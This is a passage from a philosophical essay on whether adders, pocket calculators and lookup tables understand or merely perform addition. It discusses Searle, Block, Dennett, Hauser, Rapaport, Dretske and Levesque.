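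Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 story "The Game" describes a still larger version. Fourteen hundred mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours. Each does a bit of calculation on binary numbers and passes the result to someone nearby. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. The students all understand binary sums and, as far as they know, have done nothing else, so the story vividly shows that no part understood the sentence. To conclude that the stadium as a whole didn't understand it either, the protagonist needs something like premise 3.

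Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. The system can't understand it either, Searle says, because the system is just a part of him.

That inference, from a whole to one of its parts, is no safer than the reverse. Someone who swallowed a small calculator wouldn't learn to add, but the calculator might go on adding. In Copeland's example, modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. McCarthy gives Searle a similar answer in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he calls the person Mr. Hyde and the process the person carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy writes that everyone will agree that Hyde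 doesn't understand Chinese, but he contends that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met.

Searle had considered two subsystems in one head and thought they were not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to say the Chinese one understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He also thought the same reasoning would imply that his stomach understands, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

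Searle is right that the systems reply begs the question if it is meant to prove that the system understands Chinese. But as a rebuttal, it only has to show that something else might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, and the memorising story doesn't rule that out.

A person could actually memorise the adder, because it has only twenty gates. A woman could learn the wiring and the three gate tables with a squiggle in place of 0 and a squoggle in place of 1. Given two rows of four marks, she would work through the gates in order and write down five marks, which anyone reading them as binary would see were the right sum. She may know very well what addition is and do her household accounts in decimal, yet not realise that she is adding here. However, the computer scientist Hector Levesque has argued, using a similar thought experiment, that a person who memorised a workable method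 for sums would have learned to add.

In the Chinese case, there is at least some reason to look for a second mind. The philosopher David Cole points out that if people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be Searle's, because his memories and beliefs have no influence on them. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone with a different history. The woman's five marks express no memories or opinions. Whatever the systems reply achieves for a fluent Chinese speaker, it gives much less reason to believe that her head contains a second mind that understands the sums and can only add numbers up to fifteen.

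### Taking a multiplier apart

Leibniz thought that nobody could find anything in the mill to explain what the whole machine does. Cognitive scientists use decomposition to explain abilities. Block describes this method in terms of homunculi, or little people in the head. A psychologist starts by imagining one intelligent homunculus who does the whole job, then replaces it with a team of smaller and stupider ones, and replaces each of those in turn, until the last ones are completely mechanical.

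His example is a machine that multiplies m by n. It has three registers, which are places that each hold one number. Register M holds m, register N starts with n, and register A will hold the answer.

1. Put 0 in A.
2. If N holds 0, stop.
3. Otherwise take 1 from N, add m to A, and go back to step 2.

Here is the machine multiplying 6 by 3.

| | N | A | A + 6 × N |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 0 | 18 |
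| After one pass | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| After two passes | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| After three passes | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The last column shows why the method always works. Each pass raises A by m and lowers m × N by the same amount, so A + m × N stays equal to m × n. When N reaches 0, A equals m × n.

No component of this machine multiplies. One can add, and the others only set a register to 0, check for 0 or subtract 1. Adding breaks down further into the operations of gates. In one kind of gate that Block describes, two switches share a circuit with an electromagnet, and when both are closed the magnet switches on and pulls a third switch shut. Block calls a component like this, whose operation doesn't break down into smaller calculations, a primitive processor. Cognitive scientists have to say what a primitive processor does, but how it does it is a question for electronics, or for physiology if the component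 is in a brain.

Which parts of an adder are its primitive processors depends on how the machine was built. Block notes that it would be possible, though silly, to make an adder in which every gate was a whole computer or a person. If each gate were a computer, the primitive processors would be the ordinary gates inside it.

If decomposition is the right way to explain an ability, premise 2 is no objection. If one box in the diagram of the multiplier knew how to multiply, the diagram would leave that ability unexplained. Likewise, any decomposition that explains understanding must end in parts that don't understand.

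But nobody has produced one yet, and the multiplier shows only how the method works for an ability. Block distinguishes intelligence, which he treats as a set of capacities such as problem solving, from intentionality, and thinks the two are related to computation in very different ways. The table above explains why register A ends up holding the numeral for eighteen, but not how that numeral could be about eighteen for the machine itself.

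### Competence first, comprehension later

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is more optimistic. He thinks that engineers and evolution can build understanding out of parts that have none, and he credits Turing with the insight that makes this believable. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett borrows his wording from Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, something can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett accepts this as a fair description of natural selection, and says Turing discovered that, in the same way, to be a perfect computing machine "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is".

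In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett describes Turing's method as starting from human clerks and breaking their work into simpler and simpler steps until no step required judgment. A clerk might have trouble telling a row of eleven nines from a row of ten. But the clerk could cross off one nine from each row at a time and see which row runs out first, which requires only recognising a single digit. Dennett calls the result competence without comprehension. It conflicts with most schools' assumption that children will become good at sums by coming to understand them.

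The engineer's understanding still seems to come first, but Dennett replies that evolution also produces competence, without a designer who understands anything. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest and gets more food as a result. The chick doesn't know this reason for its behaviour, and nobody knew it when the behaviour evolved. Somebody did know why each carry in an adder should go to the left, but the adder, like the chick, works without any record of the reason.

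Dennett says that a processor "sorta understands addition", in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when called upon and puts the sum in the right place. He doesn't claim that it really knows what arithmetic is. A few levels up, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says he sorta understands E = mc². He sees no principled line where true comprehension begins, just as there was none between the first mammals and the sorta mammals before them. All the other abilities of living things come from parts that comprehend nothing, and Dennett asks why comprehension should be "the lone exception".

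Dennett's "sorta" may assume what he needs to show. If "sorta understands" means "understands a little", people who agree with Searle that the amount is zero will want a reason to change their minds. If it means "acts in some ways as if it understood", they can accept it and reply that adding more levels of such parts only improves the acting. Searle made a related complaint in 1990 about an earlier version of Dennett's view. He described a machine that multiplies six by eight as a chain of ever more ignorant homunculi, the lowest of whom can only say "Zero one, zero one", and remarked that on this picture the higher levels are "all just as-if".

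The comparison with mammals shows that a category can be real without having a sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that an adder has even a little understanding. Biologists count certain extinct animals as "sorta" mammals because they can trace a line of descent and point to features, such as details of the jaw, that those animals already shared with mammals. Anyone who puts an adder at the bottom of a scale of understanding has to say which features of understanding it already has. Dennett proposes reliable performance, which is a good candidate only if understanding consists of abilities. Searle's claim that the adder has zero understanding is no better supported, since he merely asserted it. But neither man thinks the adder really understands addition, so they disagree less than their vocabulary suggests.

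### Neurons don't know sums either

Premise 3 implies that a child's brain doesn't understand addition, because the brain consists of neurons and other cells, none of which understands it. The philosopher Margaret Boden would say that people understand things, not brains, but premise 3 rules out the child's understanding too, because no part of her body understands addition. Anyone who thinks that she does understand it must either give up premise 3 or follow Leibniz and look for something in her that has no parts.

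The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland write in *Could a Machine Think?* that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". They were answering Searle's gymnasium thought experiment, in which each person plays the part of one neuron. They calculated that a fair simulation of a brain, with a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, would need the populations of more than 10,000 earths. If someone did assemble it, the Churchlands would presume that it could think until there was evidence that it couldn't.

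Cole makes the same point by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and can feel itself firing. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their joint activity amounts to understanding English, although it does. Even a conscious component is badly placed to judge whether the whole understands, and this includes the man in the room.

Searle himself doesn't need premise 3. He says machines can obviously think, since people are machines that do. But he denies that a formal pattern is enough for understanding, whatever material it is in. He attributes understanding to the brain's causal powers, meaning what its biology can bring about. To separate the pattern from these powers, he imagines a man opening and shutting valves in a network of water pipes, where every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system gives the right answers, but Searle holds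 that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He allows that other materials might have the necessary powers, so Martians might think with different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. On his view understanding, like magnetism, depends on having the right parts as well as the right arrangement.

The pipes are less persuasive than the original room, where Searle could report from his own case that he understood nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the verdict on the pipes depends on the intuition that waterworks don't understand, which is the intuition behind Leibniz's mill. Searle's conclusion is also limited to what a program can do by itself, whereas an adder is a physical object with causal powers of its own. The Chinese Room doesn't rule out that those powers produce understanding, although nobody has given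 a reason to think they do.

The Churchlands point out that a brain's powers include smelling bad when it rots and harbouring slow viruses, and Searle presumably doesn't require either from an artificial mind. They argue that he must mean the powers that matter for intelligence, and that experiments have to determine which those are. They cite Carver Mead's chips at the California Institute of Technology, which do much of what a retina and a cochlea do without any neurochemicals. The Churchlands don't say that the artificial retina sees, so the chips show only that some of the nervous system's work doesn't depend on its chemistry.

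In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a different case, in which surgeons replace the cells of someone's brain one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would probably keep speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. A child who went through this would still carry correctly, catch her own mistakes and explain why 11 + 6 equals 6 + 11, but on Searle's view she would at some point stop understanding addition. Searle can accept this, but then understanding makes no difference to anything a teacher could find out.

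The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese Room understands no Chinese, but they object to his confidence that no system of that general kind ever could. They compare his argument to one a critic might have made against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, sees nothing, and concludes that moving forces around can't produce light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but the hand moves about a million billion times too slowly for anyone to see them. The demonstration looks convincing only to people who know little about light, and the Churchlands think Searle's audience knows similarly little about meaning.

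This analogy doesn't support the claim that the adder understands addition too faintly for anyone to notice. A physicist can use Maxwell's theory to calculate how fast the magnet would have to move to light up the room, but nobody knows how to calculate how many gates understanding would take or how they would have to be connected.

### What the step from parts to whole can prove

Premise 3 would be true if understanding were like weight, which a whole has only if some of its parts do. But people can't consistently accept the premise if they believe that they understand things and are made of cells that don't. Without it, the fact that no gate understands addition shows only that if the adder does, it must be because of how its parts are organised, what they are made of, or how the whole is connected to the world around it.

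The failure of premise 3 doesn't show that the adder understands anything, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, no gate in the adder speaks Portuguese, and neither does the adder, but that is because the whole circuit can do nothing that speaking Portuguese involves, not because the gates can't speak it. A good argument that the adder doesn't understand addition would likewise identify something that understanding addition requires and show that the circuit as a whole lacks it.

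## If calculating is thinking, does a pocket calculator think?

People who deny that an adder understands anything usually think it lacks something that understanding requires, such as consciousness or free will. The philosopher Larry Hauser considered several objections of this kind to the claim that his pocket calculator, Cal, thinks, and concluded that none of them is a good reason to deny it. He presented the argument at a conference in 1991, and *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains his essay, the computer scientist William Rapaport's comments from the conference, and Hauser's reply.

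The argument is short:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Each premise sounds obvious on its own. A girl doing sums in her head is thinking, and everyone says that calculators add and subtract. But most people would deny that Cal thinks, and anyone sure of that can conclude instead that one of the premises is false. Hauser replies that the premises are much more compelling than the intuition against the conclusion. He compares that intuition to Descartes's view that animals have no minds, which Descartes defended partly by saying that oysters and sponges are "too imperfect" to have them. Hauser also finds it ironic that philosophers once denied minds to animals because animals can't do things like mathematics, and now deny minds to machines because machines lack the senses and emotions that animals have.

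Premise 1 may sound obvious only because we think of people when we hear it. By the same reasoning, a crane would get exercise, because lifting weights is exercise and a crane lifts weights. A crane does lift weights but gets no exercise, so the mistake is in the premise that lifting weights is exercise, which is true of people but not of machines. A crane has no body that the effort could tire or strengthen. Hauser in effect asks his opponents to say what a calculator lacks that thinking requires, and he rejects any standard that implies that people don't think or that we can't tell whether they do.

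### Consciousness and free will

One answer is that Cal, Hauser's pocket calculator, has no experiences, so it isn't really calculating. Hauser replies that none of us can check who or what else is conscious. If consciousness were our standard for thinking, we ought to doubt whether our neighbours think. We don't, so he infers that we use some other standard.

Thinking may differ from the signs by which we recognise it, as an illness differs from its symptoms, so correct sums may not be enough to show that a pocket calculator thinks. Each of us knows from our own case that adding can come with experience, and other people resemble us in anatomy, upbringing and behaviour. A calculator resembles us in little more than giving correct sums. We can therefore trust that other people are conscious and doubt that a calculator is, without applying a double standard.

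A different weakness of the objection is that nobody has shown that calculating requires experience. Hauser (1997) points out in *Searle's Chinese Box* that if calculators have no awareness, that could mean either that they don't calculate or that calculating doesn't require awareness. Rapaport describes someone who never learned to add but can follow instructions for pressing the buttons. He says she is adding, although she could truthfully say that she doesn't know how. She is conscious the whole time, so a lack of consciousness can't explain why she doesn't know how to add.

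Another common objection is that computers have no will of their own and "can only do what we tell them". Hauser asks what the evidence for free will would be. If it is a feeling of freedom, we can't detect it in anyone else, and if it is something else, we can't be sure we have it ourselves. Rapaport adds that people's physical makeup limits them too. He also denies that calculators are entirely predictable, since many can do things their manuals don't mention. For example, entering 2, pressing × and then pressing = three times will often give 16, the fourth power of 2.

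That example shows only that a calculator can surprise its owner. A better reason to set free will aside is that calculating hardly requires it. The human computer in Turing's comparison had no authority to depart from the rules, yet nobody doubts that this person was calculating.

### Do Cal's numerals mean anything to Cal?

Searle objects that a computer's symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer. Hauser suspects that "to the computer" reintroduces consciousness under another name, unless someone can point to an observable difference between symbols that mean something to a system and symbols that don't. He thinks Dretske did better in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental", by naming such a difference.

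Dretske thinks the difference between a person and a computer is causal. A computer can store the fact that every dog is an animal in a line of code, and a person can believe it. But seeing or hearing a dog can bring the word "dog" to the person's mind, while no dog affects the line of code. Dretske requires of any system that uses symbols "that some of its symbols be actual signs of the conditions they signify". He also applies this to arithmetic. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he denies that computers even perform arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings.

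Hauser first replies that if we can mean something by a word only when we have perceived what it stands for, someone blind from birth can't mean anything by "red". Yet a blind speaker can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and that colours are to sight roughly what tones are to hearing. The writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and Hauser thinks it absurd to suppose that most of the words in her books meant little or nothing to her. Rapaport points out that Keller still had causal links to things through touch. Hauser allows that a speaker may need such links for some words before any word can mean anything. Cal has no other words to rely on, so it needs at least one such link of its own.

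Hauser's second reply is that our connection with numbers can't be like our connection with dogs, because nobody sees or touches the number two and numbers don't cause anything. He thinks the most Dretske could reasonably demand is an ability to count, so that "2" reliably comes up in response to pairs of things. Those things needn't be in the outside world, since someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths or the carries in a mental addition. Hauser argues that if Cal can count key presses and the repetitions of a loop in its program, it has enough contact with reality to mean two by "10", the binary numeral for two.

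Rapaport objects that Cal can't count either of those things, since it is only a pocket calculator. Its display doesn't normally show how many times someone has pressed a key, since pressing the 1 key twice gives 11. Hauser nevertheless kept the claim about counting in the published essay, *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993). By the time of *Searle's Chinese Box*, he credited calculators only with detecting key presses.

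Rapaport's correction may be slightly too strong. On many calculators, someone who enters 0 + 1 and keeps pressing = will see 1, 2, 3, which is a count of the presses. A full adder, the five-gate unit that handles one column of a sum, is even simpler and meets the demand without anyone setting it up. It outputs 10, binary for two, whenever exactly two of its three input wires are at 1. If reliably producing the right numeral is enough for meaning two, then five gates can mean two. But they would also have to mean something else, because if people swap the labels on the voltages, the same output gives the number of wires in the other state. So either meaning requires very little, or it requires more than a reliable count.

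Rapaport proposes a different link for Cal, between the numerals on its keys and display and the data structures in its wiring, which he regards as numbers. He admits that these structures are arguably just more numerals. In that case Cal only converts one notation into another, as someone could do with a Latvian–Korean dictionary without knowing a word of either language.

A reliable count would not have been enough for Dretske, who also required that the meaning of an internal state help to produce behavior. Hauser's summary leaves this requirement out, but Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as a Mark of the Mental") quotes the relevant passages from the 1985 lecture. A police dog that sniffs out marijuana has an internal state that occurs when marijuana is nearby and makes the dog wag its tail. Despite this causal link, Dretske denies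 that the dog believes there is marijuana in the bag, because "it isn't this content that wags the tail". When he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, he says, the meaning of his internal state does help to produce the movement.

Dretske uses a doorbell to explain how a meaning could do this. A ring means that someone is at the door because rings and visitors regularly go together. Experiencing that pairing changes how people process the sound, so the pairing that gives the ring its meaning also helps to explain what they do. Cal would fail this test even if it kept a perfect tally. No pairing between its internal states and numbers of things has ever changed how it processes those states, because the manufacturer fixed the processing in advance.

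Beckermann thinks Dretske draws the line in the wrong place. Suppose a dog called Hasso has learned that a bell means there is food in the kitchen. The doorbell explanation fits Hasso as well as it fits a person, so it can't be what separates people from dogs. Beckermann also denies that anyone responds to what a sign actually means. If Hasso's owner starts ringing the bell for rain instead of food, Hasso will still run to the kitchen. People also act on the meaning they have learned to associate with a sign, even after the sign's meaning has changed.

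Beckermann himself holds that a system understands a sign if it associates the sign with the right state of affairs, and that flexible behaviour is the evidence for this. When the bell rings, Hasso may run to the kitchen, turn round if he is already there, jump out of a window to get past a locked door, or stay on the sofa because he isn't hungry. The assumption that he expects food in the kitchen explains all of this behaviour, whereas a single fixed response to the bell would not. Beckermann sees no reason in principle why a machine that can sense and learn couldn't understand signs in the same way.

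Cal doesn't meet even this more generous standard. It can't learn, it senses only its keys, and what it does with "17" depends only on which key comes next. The standard also satisfies Hauser's rule, since people and dogs meet it and anyone can see that they do. It therefore gives a fair reason to deny that Cal understands its numerals. If calculating with numerals counts as thinking only when the calculator understands them, the standard also shows that Cal doesn't think.

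*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) offers a practical reason for taking talk of meaning more seriously for people than for calculators. Such talk helps us make sense of people's complicated actions, whereas we can learn what we want to know about a calculator from a physical account of its circuits. This understates how useful arithmetic is for predicting calculators. Anyone who knows that a calculator adds can tell, without opening the case, that it will display the same result for 10 + 7 as for 11 + 6. But the prediction only requires that the numerals mean something to the person making it.

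### Would it matter if Cal could do more?

Cal's lack of versatility leads to the last of the four objections Hauser considers, which concerns the unity of minds. Rapaport dismisses the oldest version, that minds have no parts, as vague and outdated. Hauser gives more weight to a modern version, that nothing thinks, or perhaps even calculates, unless it has enough connected mental abilities of various kinds. He concedes that this requirement seems to exclude Cal without excluding any people, and Rapaport complains that the concession undercuts Hauser's own argument.

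Hauser defends his view by comparing Cal with Sparky, a laptop programmed to compute the same arithmetical functions by exactly the same procedure. Sparky can do many other things, or could at least be programmed to. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, when both reach the same answer by the same steps. Hauser therefore asks which other abilities a thing must have in order to calculate, how many of them, and above all why. He adds that Cal's procedure need not be the one people normally use, as long as a person could follow it by hand and would be calculating while doing so.

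Rapaport agrees that Sparky calculates if Cal does, but denies that Sparky's other abilities bring it closer to thinking. He doubts that word processing is a mental ability, and Sparky's word processor has no connection with its calculating program. He imagines an endless extension of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, in which a calculator, a word processor, a database, an email program and so on all run at once and share their data. He says a computer running that program could perhaps be said to think.

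The Sparky example shows that an ability irrelevant to a sum makes no difference to whether a machine calculates, but some abilities are relevant to sums. If a child forgets the carry in 9 + 8 and writes 7, she may notice that the answer is smaller than either number and try again. Her sense of how big numbers are affects how she uses the procedure, so she does more than follow Cal's steps. This partly answers Hauser's "why", at least for understanding, because the child's other abilities can change how she carries out the calculation and what she makes of the result.

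### One mental ability, or most of them?

Rapaport thinks that Hauser's conclusion is true or false depending on how many mental abilities "thinking" requires. In the minimal sense, one is enough, while in the maximal sense, something must have all or most of them to think. He treats the maximal sense as roughly the same as passing the Turing Test, in which a machine has to converse in writing so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. He also distinguishes several claims that "calculating is thinking" could express.

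| Reading of "calculating is thinking" | Rapaport's verdict |
|---|---|
| Whatever does arithmetic thinks, in the minimal sense | Acceptable but unexciting |
| Whatever does arithmetic thinks, in the maximal sense | False |
| Whatever thinks does arithmetic | False |
| Whatever computes thinks | False |
| Whatever thinks computes | True, he believes, but contentious |

Hauser's argument works only on the first reading, and Rapaport compares its conclusion to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he accepts in a very weak sense of "belief". Cal doesn't think in the maximal sense, partly because it lacks what Rapaport calls a full theory of arithmetic. It can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers, and no one can reasonably say that it knows what adding is, what the number 1 is, or how that number relates to the numeral "1". Rapaport would credit a suitably programmed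 computer with all of this.

Rapaport doesn't give enough support for even the minimal conclusion. He explains the minimal sense by saying that if someone is calculating, we can truly say that they are thinking. But "someone" means a person, and the crane example shows that what is true of people who lift or calculate may not be true of machines that do the same.

The two senses are also poor tests of whether an adder understands addition. A machine with one mental ability might understand nothing about sums, and a person can understand addition without most of the abilities that the Turing Test requires. Rapaport lists a grasp of arithmetic as part of maximal thinking, but it is only a small part, and Cal could lack it even if Hauser were right that Cal thinks.

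### Is the dispute about Cal or about a word?

In his reply, Hauser denies that "thinking" has two senses. By "thinking" he means having some mental properties, such as seeing, wanting, believing or calculating. His cat, Mary Jane, knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. She would fail the Turing Test, as would every dog and chimpanzee, but he thinks it would be wrong to conclude that she thinks only in some lesser sense. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, yet both contain water in the same sense. He adds that we need evidence to claim an extra meaning for a word, and quotes Searle: "One does not multiply meanings beyond necessity."

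Hauser is right that a difference of degree doesn't give a word two meanings. But the comparison with the lake helps Cal only if Cal has at least a little mental ability, and Hauser's opponents think it has none. Hauser makes this point himself when he explains why his conclusion isn't trivial. Rapaport had wondered how anyone could deny that Cal calculates, and Hauser answers that Searle and Dretske both deny it, and that they deny Cal any mental ability at all.

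Hauser and Rapaport disagree mainly about a word. They both hold that Cal does arithmetic and lacks nearly every other mental ability, and anyone with a calculator can check whether it counts key presses. Their disagreement with Dretske is more substantial, because it concerns what makes a symbol mean something to the system that uses it. That question also affects what we should say about police dogs and about machines more capable than Cal. Experiments on Cal won't settle it, because all three already agree about what Cal does.

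The exchange seems to have drawn little direct reply. *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), Rapaport's side of it in *Minds and Machines*, has six citations in the Scopus database. Hauser kept to his position in *Searle's Chinese Box*, where he writes that "even lowly pocket calculators, really have mental properties", and calls this view naive AI. He argues that behaviour that leads us to say a machine calculates or recognises a command is evidence that it does, and that the opposing arguments are too weak to outweigh this evidence. He contrasts his view with the "high church" view of cognitive scientists who believe that computers can think but that none does yet. His heavy reliance on how people talk weakens his argument, because people also say that calculators don't think.

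Rapaport had already asked how little a device could do and still think in the minimal sense. Cal Jr. can only add, and the four-bit circuit is a smaller version of it. MiniCal can add only 2 and 3. MicroCal, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a cardboard card with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back. NanoCal is a piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it. Rapaport thinks that Hauser, to be consistent, would have to say that MiniCal thinks. He is tempted to draw the line between physical devices that execute a program and things that merely have writing on them, which would rule out the cardboard and the paper. But MiniCal could be a box with one button that lights up a 5, and it is hard to say how such a box adds 2 and 3 rather than just displaying an answer that somebody else worked out.

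## Does it matter whether the sum is looked up or worked out?

A box with one button that lights up a 5 has a single answer stored in it. If someone stored an answer for every pair of numbers from 0 to 15, the box would hold 256 answers and give the same sums as the four-bit adder. A store with one answer for each possible input is called a lookup table. Most people feel that such a table only repeats sums that somebody else worked out. If they are right, whether a machine adds depends on how it gets its answers as well as whether they are correct.

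### Every sensible conversation in a table

In the best-known argument of this kind, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing Test without thinking. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so Block imagines a large team recording every string in which one party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It answers each later remark the same way, using the conversations that match everything typed so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.

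Block is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity but no intelligence, so the definition must be wrong. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Under psychologism, Martians whose mental processes differ from ours could still be intelligent, as long as those processes weren't like the machine's.

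Block says in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. Its lack of intelligence therefore doesn't depend on people having written its lines, though Block encourages that thought with his story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. People design adders too, but on Block's view that doesn't by itself count against them.

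An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which allows more conversations than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence must hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. Some would repair the definition by requiring a system to find its replies without an exponentially growing search. Block points out that this adds a condition on the inner process, and he was arguing that the definition needs one.

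That reply works as an objection to a definition, but it is less helpful to a teacher or a judge who wants to know what right answers are evidence of in the actual world.

### The Summation Room

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) is about the question of evidence. Searle had said that a man could memorise the Chinese Room's rulebook and still understand no Chinese. Levesque thinks this depends on what is in the book. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, so he replaces Chinese with sums. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers from people outside and uses a book to find the total.

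Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then to the section that matches the second, and after twenty such steps copies out the total printed there. Levesque agrees with Searle that this isn't adding, even if the person somehow memorises the book, because it is no different from phoning a friend for the answer.

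But Book A would have (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ answers. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, or 10¹²⁰ answers per atom. An abridged edition wouldn't help, because one with 10²⁰ answers would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random sheet of numbers.

Book B is a pamphlet. It has a 10 by 10 table with entries from 00 to 18, and four procedures that mention only digits and where to write them:

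1. PROC1 takes two digits and finds the entry in the table where their row and column meet.
2. PROC2 combines one digit with a three-digit running total by using PROC1 three times. Given 7 and 158, it looks up 7 and 8 and gets 15, then looks up the 1 with the 5 and gets 06, then looks up the 0 with the 1 and gets 01. The last digits of those entries, taken from right to left, make 165.
3. PROC3 applies PROC2 to each of the twenty digits in a column.
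4. PROC4 starts with the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of its total, and passes the other digits to the next column as a starting value.

Adding ten columns of twenty digits, with three lookups per digit, takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. A person could easily memorise the table and the steps for using it, and Levesque claims that anyone who did would have learned to add. Most people learned to add columns of figures in much the same way.

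Book B still contains a table, but ordinary schoolwork relies on one too. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She recalls 7 × 8 from memory instead of working it out, and uses it as one step in a longer method.

Levesque also describes two books with larger tables. With Book D, the person works on two digits at a time. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person uses it to go through the list one number at a time, with separate instructions for the carries.

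| Method | What one lookup covers | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition in binary | Two bits | 4 |
| Book B | Two digits | 100 |
| Book D | Two two-digit numbers | 10,000 |
| Book C | Two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| Book A | The whole list | 10²⁰⁰ |

Levesque counts Books C and D as ways of adding, in base 10¹⁰ and base 100 respectively, so a large table doesn't disqualify a method. But if the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, and the person did it with a single use of Book C's device, Levesque would not call that knowing how to add, even though the table is the same.

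He explains this as a "courtesy" we extend to the person with Book B, who strictly speaking knows only how to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. We say this person "knows how to add" because we can see how easily the method would adapt to other lists, whereas a single lookup shows nothing about how to add them.

Levesque ends by siding with Turing, who thought behaviour was what counted. But he judges Book A as Block judges the conversation machine, accepting that someone could produce all the right sums without adding. He and Block disagree only about whether that possibility should worry anyone, given that nobody will ever meet such a person.

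### Gates and rows

The contrast between the books also applies to hardware. Many computers work with 64-bit numbers. A plain chain of 64 full adders, with five gates each, adds two such numbers using 320 gates. A table for the same job needs 2¹²⁸ rows, one for every possible pair.

| Bits in each number | Gates in the chain | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 256 |
| 8 | 40 | 65,536 |
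| 16 | 80 | About 4.3 billion |
| 32 | 160 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 64 | 320 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Each extra bit adds five gates to the chain but makes the table four times as long. The table for 64-bit numbers would fit in the universe, unlike Book A, but even if each atom could store one bit of an answer, it would be a cube of silicon more than seven kilometres high.

For single bits, there is no real difference between looking up the sum and working it out. The four cases a half adder handles form a complete lookup table for the sum of two bits, and an engineer could replace its two gates with a four-row memory without affecting the rest of the circuit. Some programmable chips build their logic from small stored tables.

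An engineer could also move gradually from gates to a full table. Replacing each full adder with an eight-row table gives the 64-bit chain 512 rows. If each table handles two columns, the total is 1,024 rows, and if each handles eight, it is just over a million. The series ends with one enormous table for all 64 columns, and there is no obvious point at which adding turns into looking up.

The two ends of the series still differ in how they extend to longer numbers. An engineer can extend the chain from 64 bits to 65 by attaching one more full adder, identical to the others, and the longer chain still computes plus. Extending the full table would take about 10³⁹ new rows. Those rows could contain anything, so whoever writes them would need something that can already add to find the right entries. The table therefore gives much less reason than the chain to say that the machine computes plus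 rather than quus, a made-up function that matches plus only up to a limit.

Faults reveal the same difference. One bad row in a 256-row table spoils one sum, but if the wire that takes the carry from the twos column to the fours column sticks at 0, 96 of the four-bit adder's 256 sums are exactly four too low. Anyone who studied those errors could infer that the machine carries from the twos column to the fours column.

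### What does the person with Book B know?

Levesque has to rule out other ways of getting the sums without adding. When there are too many answers to store, he argues, the only option is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however odd, if it uses no outside source and adapts easily to other lists. His precedent is a method of multiplying long numbers that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962. It is clearly multiplication, though it takes far fewer steps than the school method and looks nothing like it.

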